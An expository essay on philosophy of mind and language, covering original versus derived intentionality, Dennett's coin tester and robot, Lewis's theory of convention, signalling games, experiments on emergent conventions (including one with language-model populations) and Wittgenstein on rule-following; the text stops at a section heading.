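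If this is correct, content is not intrinsic in the metaphysical sense, but it can still be original. The two women's thoughts differ because the women have been drinking and washing in different liquids. A liquid isn't about anything, and nobody had to interpret either woman's thoughts. Searle rejected Putnam's conclusion. He held that each woman's mind already determines what counts as water for her, roughly as whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes these experiences, and that different liquids count as water for each woman because the experiences belong to different women. But he could have accepted Putnam's conclusion without giving up the distinction between original and derived intentionality.

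An example from the philosopher Tyler Burge is more awkward. A man who has had arthritis in his ankles for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge argued that the man's belief was about arthritis, and therefore false, because other people use the word only for a disease of the joints. If they had also used it for ailments of the thigh, the same man with the same bodily history would have had a different belief, which might have been true. On this view, the content of the man's belief depends partly on other people. A defender of original intentionality can accept this for some thoughts but not for all, since the content of the doctors' thoughts would then depend on someone else in turn.

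Original content also differs from non-conventional content. The drawing for Mr X in Grice's example needs no convention, but it is about Mr X's wife only because somebody meant it to be, so its content is derived. Conversely, if conventions can exist among creatures without thoughts, a signal could be conventional and have original content. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa hold that words and street signs derive their content from thoughts, but they allow for other views in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006). They note that someone might trace the meaning of vervet calls to involuntary responses, or think that public language came first and that thoughts got their content when people internalised it. On either view, some content would still be original, but it would belong to the calls or to the language.

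Finally, a state can be about something without being conscious. The farmer still believes that Paris is in France while she is busy milking. Searle counted unconscious beliefs as intentional, and he denied that every conscious state is about something. In his view, an experience "of" anxiety is the anxiety itself, whereas a fear of snakes is distinct from the snakes it is about. Some philosophers think that original intentionality ultimately depends on consciousness, but that is a theory about where it comes from, not part of what "original" means.

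### Made by someone else

Horst separates two things someone might mean by calling a symbol's content derived. The first is causal. On Horst's definition, X has a semantic property P derivatively if another thing Y has P and Y's having P is at least part of the cause of X's having it. The second is the conceptual claim that "means" and "is about" express one property when applied to symbols and another when applied to mental states, and that the property of symbols has to be explained by reference to mental states. The word "healthy" works like this, since a diet is healthy in a different sense from a person, and explaining what a healthy diet is requires mentioning healthy people.

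Causal dependence is too common to be what matters for the regress. Suppose a teacher tells a boy that a cow's stomach has four compartments, and he believes her. Her belief helps cause him to have a belief with the same content, so the content of his belief is derived by Horst's causal definition. But the boy can draw conclusions from his belief, and he can keep it after the teacher has forgotten the fact or changed her mind. She caused him to have the belief, but she doesn't make it about cows in the way that French speakers make "vache" a word for cows. People learn most of what they know from others, so if causal dependence were enough to make content derived, few adult beliefs would be original.

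In the sense that matters for the regress, content is derived when saying what it consists in requires mentioning what somebody else thinks or intends, as it does for the French word. So a thing's content is not shown to be derived just because someone made the thing, or even gave it most of its information. Parents may plan a child and teach her to talk, but her beliefs are still her own. Likewise, showing that engineers caused a machine to have certain states does not show that those states are about something only because the engineers say so.

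Horst also finds a gap in the case that Searle and the philosopher Kenneth Sayre made against computational theories of mind. They needed to show that symbols can have only derived content and that mental states never have it. In Horst's view, they showed only that some familiar symbols, such as written words and symbols in computers, derive their content from people, and they gave no argument for the claim about mental states. Fodor made an exception for mental symbols, holding that they have their content "in the first instance", that beliefs inherit it from them, and that sentences inherit it from beliefs.

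### An encyclopedia, a shopping list and a thermostat

An encyclopedia is a clear case of derived content. Dennett and Haugeland remark that it contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people made for their own use. They then imagine putting its text into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might think she was corresponding with a person, but the system would have no goals except those its makers gave it. Even a chess computer, which has internal states that represent the position on the board, seems to be only a toy. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought a persuasive theme rather than an argument. The examples become less clear as they go on, because the name "Elba" in the printed volume gets its meaning from how people use it, while the chess computer's states guide its moves whether or not anyone reads them.

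A shopping list shows again that derived content need not be conventional. The word "milk" on the list means milk because English speakers use it that way. A squiggle that only the shopper understands means milk because she decided that it should. Either way, the list gets its content from somebody's thoughts. (It can also fail to match the facts without being wrong. If she comes home with cream, she has made the mistake, not the list.)

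The parts of a thermostat need to be considered separately. The numbers on its dial have derived content, like any other numerals. The metal strip inside it bends as the room cools, so it indicates the temperature in Dretske's sense, and it would do so even if nobody had found a use for it. Someone who says that the thermostat thinks the room is too cold is probably ascribing only as-if intentionality to it, as Searle's gardener does to her lawn. But if the strip sticks and the heating stays off on a freezing night, it is natural to say that the thermostat has got the temperature wrong. This is more than a metaphor, because the owner installed it to keep track of the temperature. Each position of the strip is supposed to correspond to a certain temperature. As long as "supposed to" refers to what the makers and owners want, this content is derived too.

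### The coin tester in Panama

Dennett accepted this sort of account for thermostats but denied that people are different in kind. He argued this in the mid-1980s with imaginary histories of two machines. The simpler machine is the coin tester in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the tester goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put it into Q, by the same physical laws, and nothing in the mechanism marks these cases as errors. The tester is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or slugs, only because its makers and users want it to detect quarters.

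Suppose someone ships the tester to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as quarters, and standard vending machines accept quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 as quarters. The tester therefore works well in a Panamanian machine, where an American quarter counts as a slug. Its state used to mean that a quarter was present and now means that a quarter-balboa is present, although nothing inside the tester has changed.

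Dennett asks when the meaning changed. If the owner of the local Pepsi franchise chose the tester because it could detect quarter-balboas, the tester was right the first time it accepted one. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance meant nothing, and the state acquired its new meaning only when someone noticed how useful the tester was and started using it. Dennett thinks that once we know these facts about selection and use, there is nothing further to find out about what the state really means.

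Believers in original intentionality can agree with all of this, since the tester only ever had derived content. They disagree with Dennett about people. He imagines that Jones, who is used to horses, is suddenly on a Twin Earth where the animals that look like horses are a different species, called schmorses. Jones sees one in a field. Believers in original intentionality will usually say that he either mistakes it for a horse or correctly takes it to be a schmorse, even if nobody can discover which. Dennett would say of Jones, as of the coin tester, that if the facts about his history and surroundings don't favour either interpretation, neither is right.

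### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's other machine is much more sophisticated. A woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. She can't count on her descendants to look after the capsule, and if she builds a fixed shelter, somebody may build a motorway through the site. So she builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and keep out of danger.

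She will be unconscious, so the robot must make its own plans. It may have to compete with other robots guarding other sleepers, or form alliances with them. It will need to keep track of its own states, and it will be able to say what it takes them to be about. Some of its projects may last a century. Another robot may even talk it into abandoning its mission for a different cause.

Anyone who thinks artefacts can have only derived intentionality must say that the robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, and that its states have content only because of the sleeper's purposes. Dennett replies that human beings are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. People can learn to ignore the interests of their genes, as the robot can learn to ignore the sleeper's, but they exist because their ancestors were good at passing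 genes on. If the content of the robot's states is derived because of its origin, the content of human mental states must be derived as well.

Genes don't want anything, and their "selfishness" is a standard example of as-if intentionality. Dennett raises this objection himself, asking, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" He answers that natural selection does the design work and genes only benefit from it. Selection has no foresight and, he says, represents nothing, but it can favour a feature for one reason and not another. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. Dennett concludes that if anything deserves to be called the original source of intentionality, it is natural selection.

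Dennett concludes that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, because the meaning depends on functions they may know nothing about. He also concludes that where a state's function is unclear, there is no fact about its content for anyone to know. Suppose some people use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call that glug too. Dennett thinks nothing settles whether they have made a mistake.

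### Rejecting the distinction or moving the source

Adams and Aizawa find four claims in an essay where Dennett told an earlier version of the robot story: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. They argue that Dennett establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to combine. If there is no distinction, it makes no sense to say that people have one kind and lack the other. And if all intentionality is derived, it has no original source, so by premise (5) nothing is about anything, which Dennett did not believe.

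Dennett avoids that result by making natural selection the source of the content of human thoughts. This keeps the distinction between original and derived intentionality and at most changes where the derivation ends. Human thoughts have derived content only if natural selection has intentionality of its own for them to derive it from. If natural selection represents nothing, human thoughts don't owe their content to the intentionality of anything else, which is what it means for their content to be original. So Dennett's account, if true, explains original intentionality. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher he counted as an ally, used natural selection to explain content in a similar way.

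Nothing uses human thoughts the way a reader uses an encyclopedia, either. *Defending Non-Derived Content* points out that people may owe some innate knowledge to their biology, but that this knowledge doesn't consist of representations that genes use. Jafarov objects that Dennett confuses biological descent with the assigning of meanings. When Searle called the content of a sentence derived, he meant that people had given the sentence the task of expressing something, and evolution doesn't give thoughts a task in that sense.

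This is a good reply on behalf of human beings, but it also supports the case for the robot. The sleeper gave the robot a purpose but did not assign meanings to its states one by one, as she would in drawing up a code. After two centuries it may be keeping track of rivers and rivals she never imagined. If her great-grandchildren agreed to read its internal states as chess moves, the robot would go on looking for energy as before, just as the people in Horst's example keep the same beliefs when the demons shuffle their interpretations.

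Dennett's best answer is to give up the word "derived" but keep the comparison between the robot and human beings. He thinks that a designer's intentions don't finally settle what a thing is for. Someone who tries to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. If the designer's intentions don't settle the matter, it can hardly matter that the robot had a conscious designer and human beings had none. Either both have content of their own or neither does. This is a strong argument against the view that a machine can't have original intentionality merely because somebody built it.

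Dretske accepted part of the point. He thought an artefact could have no original intentionality when it was made, but could acquire it by learning from its surroundings. Dennett found this exception arbitrary, because natural selection is also trial and error, spread over many generations.

The comparison gives much less support to the claim that there is sometimes no fact about what people think. That claim follows only if function alone fixes content, and Searle would not have agreed that it does. Dennett also went too far when he said that human intentionality is derived in the same way as that of robots, books and maps. The robot uses its own states to find its way about, whereas a map needs somebody to read it.

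### Derived content in the head

Dennett once wrote that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than a list on paper. This is plausible if the list in the head is made of words. A shopper who silently repeats "milk, eggs, bread" is using English words, which mean what they do by convention. But it doesn't follow that her belief that she is out of milk also gets its content from a convention.

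Adams and Aizawa had a similar dispute with the philosopher Andy Clark. In 1998 Clark and David Chalmers argued that the mind can extend beyond the body. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. They said that what he has in the notebook can count among his beliefs. Adams and Aizawa objected in 2001 that thinking must involve content that is not derived, and the writing in a notebook has only derived content. Clark replied that some of the content inside people's heads is derived too. Someone reasoning about two sets may picture overlapping circles. By a convention of logic diagrams, the overlap stands for the things that belong to both sets, yet picturing the circles is clearly part of her thinking.

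Adams and Aizawa replied by distinguishing the mental image from the circles it depicts. The image needs no convention to represent circles, but the circles need one to represent sets. The same goes for a memorised map. A traveller who has learned the map of the London Underground by heart can picture a red line running from left to right. Her memory is of a red line without any convention, but the line stands for the Central line because the people who drew the map chose that colour.

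This shows that the memory has some original content. It is less convincing as an argument that the memory has no derived content, since the traveller uses it to decide which train to catch, and that decision depends on what the red line stands for. Her memory seems to have both kinds of content. Adams and Aizawa could probably accept this, because they had already conceded that it was unclear how much of each thought process had to involve underived content.

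How much of the content in the head is derived matters for deciding whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. It matters less for the regress, because some original content is enough to stop it. The traveller must be able to think about railways before she can use a red line to stand for one, just as the man in Horst's example must be able to think of Lincoln before he can choose a symbol for him.

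## Conventions that arise without prior agreement

The appeal to original intentionality rejects premise (1) of the regress argument, that whatever represents does so by a convention. Premise (2), that a convention needs parties who already have states that represent, is also open to doubt. Hume thought that conventions need no promises, and gave the example of two men who fall into the same rhythm as they row a boat. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis turned Hume's idea into an exact definition. The definition still mentions many mental states, and later philosophers have tried to do without some or all of them.

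### Dinner at Luigi's

Suppose two friends want to have dinner together every Friday but can't get in touch beforehand. Their town has two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, which they like equally. They care only about ending up at the same one. This is a coordination problem, because there is more than one way to succeed and each friend's best choice depends on what the other does. They can't work out where to go by reasoning alone, since they have no more reason to choose one restaurant than the other. But if they happen to meet at Luigi's one Friday, each has some reason to try it again the next week, and after a few months neither would think of going anywhere else.

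Lewis took conventions to be regularities of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his 1969 definition in full. Slightly simplified, it says that a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. People's preferences among the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same.
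4. If at least all but one of them conform, everyone prefers that the last one conform too.
5. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, and if at least all but one followed it instead, everyone would prefer that the last one follow it too.

Lewis added that these facts must be common knowledge in the group, which means roughly that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

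The two friends meet all these conditions. Condition 3 rules out cases where one of them is trying to avoid the other. Condition 4 separates conventions from things that people do regardless of their neighbours. A hunter who can catch hares by herself doesn't mind whether anyone else hunts them, so hunting hares isn't a convention even if everybody does it. Condition 5 makes conventions arbitrary, since the friends could just as well have settled on Fabio's. (Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions, so the convention can survive a missed Friday.)

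The definition doesn't require the friends to have agreed on Luigi's, or even to be able to talk. This is how Lewis escaped the regress that Russell and Quine had found in the idea that language began with an agreement. He thought a convention could begin by chance, or because one option stood out from the rest, and that each success then made that option stand out more. The economist Thomas Schelling had shown how well people can coordinate on an option that stands out. He asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they couldn't discuss it first, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that an option's standing out gives nobody a reason to choose it unless they can assume that the others will. That is a problem for Lewis's account of how conventions begin, but not for his definition.

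The friends do need to think, however. Each expects the other to be at Luigi's, and this expectation is about a person and a restaurant. Their preferences are about possible evenings, and common knowledge adds thoughts about each other's thoughts. So premise (2) is true on Lewis's definition. The definition ends the regress of agreements by relying on beliefs and preferences that already have content, but it doesn't explain where that content comes from.

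### Truthfulness and trust

Lewis applied his definition to signals first. His example was the sexton who used lanterns in a belfry to tell Paul Revere what the British soldiers were doing. No lantern meant the soldiers were staying home, one meant they were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The sexton and Revere had a coordination problem, because any other pairing of lanterns with troop movements would have worked if both men had followed it.

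Ordinary sentences are harder to account for, because hearers seldom all respond with the same action. "There's a cow in the lane" may lead a farmer to fetch a rope and a motorist to slow down. Both come to believe that there is a cow in the lane, but coming to believe something isn't an action, and Lewis's 1969 definition covered only actions. In "Languages and Language" (1975), he broadened it to include regularities of belief. He now required that people's expectation that others will conform give each of them a good reason to conform. That reason may be practical, as it is for drivers, or it may be evidence that something is true.

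Lewis then defined a language as a function that assigns truth conditions to sentences. English is one such function, and another is the same except that "cow" stands for wolves and "wolf" for cows. Both exist as abstract objects, so something has to explain why the people in the farmer's village speak the first and not the second. Lewis answered that a group uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, sustained by the group's interest in communication. People are truthful in a language if they try not to utter sentences that are false in it, and trusting if they believe that the sentences they hear from others are true in it.

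The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* sets out the conditions under which a population uses a language by convention. In an English-speaking village, nearly everyone is truthful and trusting in English and believes that the others are too. This belief gives each villager a reason to continue. A speaker who wants her neighbours to know about a cow has reason to use words they will understand, and if speakers generally try to tell the truth, a hearer has evidence that there is a cow. The villagers also prefer that everyone keep to English, although another language would have served them as well. All of these facts are mutual knowledge.

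One difficulty is lying. Someone who expects to be believed has a reason to speak the truth if she wants her neighbours to know it, but an equally good reason to lie if she wants to deceive them. *Symbol Systems* describes two counterexamples to the 1969 version of the theory. In the first, a population of inveterate liars has a language without any regularity of truthfulness. In the second, a town conventionally collects its rubbish on Tuesdays, so its workers are "truthful" in a language where collecting rubbish is a sentence that means it is Tuesday, but nobody speaks that language. Stephen Schiffer's remedy was to replace truthfulness with a convention about what speakers mean. This handles both cases, because the liars mean something by what they say and the workers mean nothing by emptying the bins. The remedy seems right, but it makes the account depend even more on what people intend.

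Jackman (1999) argues in *Convention and Language* that Lewis's account requires speakers to have thoughts that real speakers couldn't have before they shared a language. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" stood for elms. The things he might say about elms, such as that they are deciduous, would also be true in a language where "elm" meant beech and "beech" meant elm. So his efforts to speak truthfully don't settle which language he was using. A defender of Lewis could answer that Putnam intended to use "elm" for elms. But if he could form that intention only because he already spoke English, the intention can't explain what made English his language. The fact that he could have asked an expert isn't enough either, since in 1750 no expert could have told water from XYZ.

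Jackman's argument is persuasive about words like "elm", whose meaning most speakers leave to other people. Staudacher (2010), in *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*, holds that conventions have to be supplemented with social norms, under which some people have more power than others. This would fit the patient who accepts his doctor's word about arthritis. Jackman's argument is less persuasive about the thoughts that a simple convention needs. The two friends could presumably recognise each other and find their way to Luigi's before they had words for each other or for the place. If so, Lewis's account can explain how a simple convention begins, but it presupposes thought.

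### People who know of no other language

Burge thought Lewis had credited the parties to a convention with too much understanding. He imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. Because its members don't know there are alternatives, condition 5 is not common knowledge among them, so their language isn't conventional by Lewis's definition, though Burge thought it was. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, adds that their mistake about the origin of their language surely doesn't deprive its words of meaning. *Language Use Without Conventions* makes a similar point about French speakers who believe that French is innate.

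Burge concluded that a convention is arbitrary because of people's situation, not their beliefs about it. A group's language is arbitrary because it arose by historical accident, not by any biological, psychological or sociological law, and because its speakers could have learned a different one with about as much effort and used it for much the same purposes. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, the members of a species can't learn anything and know their vocabulary and grammar innately. Their language isn't conventional, because they could never have had another. Members of Burge's society may believe the same about their own language, but they are wrong because they could have learned a different one.

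Burge took one piece of knowledge out of the definition, and Ruth Millikan went much further. On her account, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that a group reproduces, largely because of the weight of precedent. People reproduce a pattern when their behaviour depends on earlier instances of it, so that if those had been different, their behaviour would have differed in a corresponding way. Children learn from their parents to loosen the lid of a jar in hot water, but this isn't a convention, because the method has its own merits and people elsewhere could easily discover it for themselves. Eating with chopsticks is a convention, since people do it mostly because others did it before them, whether they want to fit in, can't imagine doing anything else, or live where chopsticks are easier to find than forks.

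Wanting to fit in is a mental state with content, but Millikan's definition doesn't require that desire, or any other reason for conforming. A society of unreflective conformists would therefore have conventions, and apparently birds that learn the local song from their neighbours would too. If Millikan is right about what conventions are, premise (2) is false. But some conventions, such as eating with chopsticks, aren't about anything. To show that convention could be a source of representation, one would need a case where creatures without thoughts have a convention that makes a sound or gesture stand for something.

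### A code that nobody chose

The philosopher Brian Skyrms looked for such conventions in a simplified version of the lantern example. In its simplest form, the game has a sender and a receiver, and the world is in one of two equally likely states. The sender detects the state and gives one of two signals. The receiver detects only the signal and performs one of two acts, each suited to a different state. If the act suits the actual state, both players get a payoff of 1, and otherwise they get nothing. For bacteria, the payoff could be more descendants, so it doesn't have to be something the players want.

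A sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's strategy assigns an act to each signal, so each has four strategies to choose from. Two combinations always succeed. Code A pairs signal 1 with state 1 and signal 2 with state 2, and code B reverses the pairing. Lewis called such combinations signalling systems. In a signalling system, either player would do worse by changing strategy alone. The players may also get stuck in a combination called pooling, for example if the sender always gives signal 1 and the receiver always performs act 1. They then succeed only half the time, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

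Skyrms used a model from evolutionary biology, the replicator dynamics, to study how a population could arrive at a signalling system. In this model, strategies that do better than average become more common, and no individual has to reason about anything. The following numbers are an illustration and not measurements. Suppose that all senders and receivers follow either code A or code B. Let x be the share of senders that use code A, and y the share of receivers that use it. A sender with code A succeeds whenever it meets a receiver with code A, so its average payoff is y. A sender with code B has an average payoff of 1 − y. The average for all senders is therefore xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). If each strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff divided by this average, the new share of senders with code A is

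x′ = xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)).

The same reasoning gives the same formula for the receivers.

Suppose that code A starts with 55 per cent of each group. Its senders succeed 55 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 50.5 per cent, so their share rises to 0.55 × 0.55 / 0.505, or about 0.599. Its senders now succeed even more often, because more of the receivers use code A. The table shows the share of code A in each group over five rounds, and what happens if it starts slightly behind.

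| Round | Code A starts at 0.55 | Code A starts at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.401 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

A small lead grows quickly because the ratio of A-users to B-users squares in every round. When senders and receivers start with different shares, code A wins if its share of senders and its share of receivers add up to more than 100 per cent. For example, if 70 per cent of senders and 20 per cent of receivers begin with code A, code B takes over. If the two shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, the population goes to an even split and stays there until some accident tips it towards one code.

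After five rounds from 0.55, almost every sender gives signal 1 in state 1, and almost every receiver responds with the act that suits state 1. Signal 1 doesn't resemble state 1, and no law of nature connects the two. No sender intended to communicate, and no receiver expected a message. The link exists because slightly more of the population happened to start with code A than with the other code. If slightly fewer had, the other code would have spread instead. Skyrms wrote that which system a population selects "is a matter of chance, not of salience". The code is arbitrary in Burge's sense because the alternative was a real possibility, even though nobody knew of it.

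This also partly answers Quine's worry about conventions that exist only in behaviour. In the model, a creature does well with code A only because the others use it, and would do badly in a population that used code B. So calling the code a convention helps explain why it persists.

One could keep Lewis's definition and deny that code A is a convention, since nobody in the model expects or prefers anything. This would save premise (2) but give up premise (1), because the signals would then represent the states without a convention. Either way, the regress argument loses a premise, provided that the signals really do represent. A defender of premise (1) would also have to say that thoughts work like this, perhaps because the parts of a nervous system signal to one another in codes that evolution or learning has settled. Skyrms applied signalling games to cases ranging from bacteria to apes,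 so the idea isn't absurd, but the model shows only that it is coherent.

### When a code fails to emerge

The illustration left out half of the possible strategies. Simon Huttegger proved that if all of them are available and the two states are equally likely, the replicator dynamics still leads to one of the two signalling systems, except from special starting points such as an exactly even split. *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) explains that this result doesn't hold if one state is more likely than the other. If state 1 occurs nine times in ten, a receiver that ignores the signals and always performs act 1 will be right that often. Senders then gain nothing by giving different signals in different states, and the population may end up pooling. This happens more often as the odds become more unequal.

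With three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, there are six signalling systems, but a population can instead arrive at partial pooling. For instance, senders may use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and use signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. Receivers then always get state 3 right but have to guess between the other two, so they succeed two thirds of the time. Huttegger and colleagues found that 4.7 per cent of starting points lead to partial pooling in the three-state game. Jeffrey Barrett simulated creatures that learn by reinforcement and found that partial pooling became more common with four states and more common still with eight. Signal 1 arguably still has a coarse meaning under partial pooling, since it separates the first two states from the third, whereas under complete pooling the signals have no meaning.

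These results describe imaginary populations. The economist H. Peyton Young doubted that the replicator dynamics describes people, who act on their beliefs and desires and not just on inherited habits. To see what people would do, Bruner and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with students at the University of California, Irvine, in groups of six senders and six receivers. In each of 60 rounds, a computer paired every sender with a receiver at random. It showed the sender a symbol such as @ or !, and the sender chose # or % to pass on. The receiver then guessed the original symbol. The researchers picked symbols with no natural order so that no pairing would stand out. After each round, players saw only what had happened in their own pair. The computer chose a few rounds at random for payment, and players earned four dollars for each success in those rounds and one dollar for each failure.

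| Game | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, equal odds | 4 | Signalling systems in general, with most players following one by round 30 |
| Two states, 70 to 30 | 8 | Seven signalling systems or near ones, one case of pooling |
| Two states, 90 to 10 | 8 | Four runs failed to reach a signalling system |
| Three states, equal odds | 10 | Three clear signalling systems |

The results mostly agree with the theory. In the seven successful runs at 70 to 30, receivers were right about 90 per cent of the time by the last ten rounds. At 90 to 10, one of the four failures was a clear case of pooling and two others came close. In the fourth, senders mostly gave the same signal in both states, but receivers kept responding to differences between the signals. None of the three-state runs ended in partial pooling, and the players were still improving when the experiment stopped, so sixty rounds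 may have been too few. Simulated learners needed about 6,800 rounds on average to reach a 95 per cent success rate with two states, and about 44,000 with three.

People may not need much reasoning to form a convention. In *How signaling conventions are established*, Cochran and Barrett (2020) found that subjects tended to follow a rule called win-stay/lose-shift with inertia. Roughly, they repeated what had worked and were slow to change what hadn't. Other experiments suggest that reasoning plays a larger part. Hawkins and colleagues (2023) could explain how people develop conventions with particular partners by assuming that they draw inferences from what each partner has said before.

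All of these subjects already had thoughts and a language. Bruner and colleagues avoided describing the game as communication, but they told senders that their choice was a "signal" to their partner, and they suspect that people who already speak a language are inclined to look for a code. The experiment is good evidence that a group can reach a convention without agreeing on one, which is Lewis's point against Russell and Quine. But it can't show that creatures without thoughts could do the same. The evidence for that is the mathematics and whatever signals biologists find among very simple organisms.

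### Going on in the same way

The economist Robert Sugden raised an objection to nearly all models in which creatures learn a convention from experience. Suppose a receiver has always responded to signal 1 with act 1. A sender will naturally expect the same response next time, but the record equally fits a pattern of act 1 until the end of the month and act 2 from then on. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had used examples like this to show that past observations never determine a single prediction. In Goodman's example of emeralds, a scientist has to decide which pattern to trust. Two creatures that have to coordinate must also extend the past in the same way as each other. If the sender continues as before and the receiver changes at the end of the month, their code will stop working.

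According to Sugden, learners can reach a convention only if they already share standards for extending a pattern, and coming to share those standards is another coordination problem. The models assume that the learners have already solved it. He concluded that the models can't replace Lewis's idea that some options stand out, since the same patterns must stand out to everyone as worth continuing.

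Sugden seems right that the models assume this. The illustration above assumed it too, by counting every new signal 1 as the same signal. But the assumption restarts the regress only if shared standards have to be thoughts, and they don't. Creatures with similar ears and nervous systems, which they may have inherited from common ancestors, will react alike to similar sounds without having any view about which sounds are similar. If a population inherits its strategies, its members needn't infer anything from the past. If one receiver's responses changed at the end of the month while the senders carried on as before, it would fail from then on and leave fewer descendants. If the whole population changed at once, the new code would work as well as the old one.

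This reply fits human languages less well. Most English sentences are too long for anyone to utter, so no convention of truthfulness and trust has covered them directly. Lewis said that we can extrapolate from the sentences people use, but there are many ways to extrapolate. Most people do it in the same way, which may explain how they communicate. It is less clear that this explains why one way is correct, which is the problem of rule-following.

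### Whether such a signal can be false

A second objection is that the signals in these models carry information but don't represent anything, because they can't be false. At the end of the illustration, signal 1 raises the probability of state 1 from 50 per cent to 99.8 per cent. That is information in the mathematical sense, and a hoofprint carries it too. Now suppose that one of the last senders with code B gives signal 1 in state 2. This is one of the two cases in a thousand where signal 1 occurs without state 1. The statistical connection between them is still the same, and it doesn't make this signal a mistake.

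A defender of the models can answer by explaining why the code persists. Receivers keep responding to signal 1 with act 1 because the signal has usually come from state 1, where that act succeeds. When a sender gives signal 1 in state 2, the signal is wrong in the sense that the condition sustaining the habit is missing and the receiver's act fails. Cows, by contrast, would leave hoofprints whether or not anyone ever followed a trail, so the success of those who read hoofprints doesn't help explain why hoofprints exist.

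This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on more than convention. It gives signals something like a biological function, so that a signal is wrong when it fails to do what earlier signals of its kind did to keep the code in use. The convention explains why signal 1 has one function and signal 2 has the other, but not what it is for a signal to have a function at all, or why failing to perform it should count as being false. The content is also rather indefinite. Each state in the game has exactly one suitable act, so in the model signal 1 could equally well be a report that state 1 obtains or an order to perform act 1. The sexton's lanterns were a report because Revere could think about the soldiers and work out for himself what to do.

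### Naming games among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a related experiment with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They put copies of a model into groups of 24, or up to 200 in some runs. In each round, two copies each picked a name from the same list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy had a record only of its own recent rounds, yet each group came to use a single name. The groups also favoured some names over others even when individual copies had initially shown no preference, which suggests that a bias can develop through interaction.

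The experiment shows that a group of models can reach a convention without a central authority or prior agreement. It can't show a convention arising from nothing, because the models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which depends on existing conventions, and the researchers explained the game and its scoring to them in ordinary language. If the models' internal states are about anything, their content may come from that writing, so the experiment doesn't remove prior representation any more than the one with students did. The names also didn't have to stand for anything. The models only had to choose the same name, as the two friends had to choose the same restaurant, whereas a signalling game also requires the signals to vary with the state of the world.

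## Rules, interpretations and shared practice

Signalling models can explain how a population settles on a code, but they leave unclear what makes one way of continuing the code correct and another a mistake. The same question arises in human languages whenever people apply old words to new cases. A girl who has learned "cow" from the animals on one farm will go on to apply it to cows she has never seen, and occasionally to a horse. She seems to have grasped a rule that settles which of these uses are right. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could follow a rule without a background of custom and training. Some of his readers use this argument to reject premise (2) of the regress argument, holding that thoughts get their content from a community's practices.

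### Reading a signpost

Suppose a signpost stands where two footpaths cross. Most walkers go the way its finger points, but nothing in the sign itself rules out reading it from the tip back towards the post. One walker reads it that way and keeps getting lost, so the parish council puts up a notice that says "Go the way the finger points". But he has always taken fingers to point from tip to wrist, so he goes the same way as before. A second notice explaining "points" would need more words, or an arrow, and he could misread those too.

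If a sign means something only when an interpretation gives it a meaning, and the interpretation is another sign, then no sign means anything. Wittgenstein wrote that an interpretation "hangs in the air together with what it interprets". This regress of interpretations resembles the regress of conventions, but it can arise with only one reader.

Wittgenstein's main example is a pupil who has learned to write out series of numbers, and whose teacher has checked his work up to 1000. Told to keep adding 2, he reaches 1000 and continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. He has understood the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Going over the old examples again won't help, because they fit his understanding as well as hers. She can say that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000, but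 she probably never thought about that particular step. If she says she meant "always write the next number but one", he may apply that phrase in his own way too.

It can seem that whatever the pupil writes agrees with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so that nothing counts as following or breaking it. Wittgenstein called this a paradox and said that it rests on a misunderstanding. He thought that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". An interpretation, strictly speaking, replaces one expression of a rule with another, and people seldom need one. A walker who grew up with signposts sees the finger and goes the way it points. If someone keeps asking him why, he will run out of reasons and can only say that this is what he does.

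This stops the regress of interpretations at its first step. It also removes the assumption, behind Von Eckardt and O'Brien's version of the argument, that anyone who uses a rule must represent it. But following a signpost must involve more than the walker's reaction, since a cow can learn to turn left at a post without following a rule. Wittgenstein added that a person goes by a signpost only where there is an established custom of doing so, and that it isn't possible for just one person to have followed a rule just once. He also denied that thinking one is following a rule is the same as following it.

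### Plus and quus

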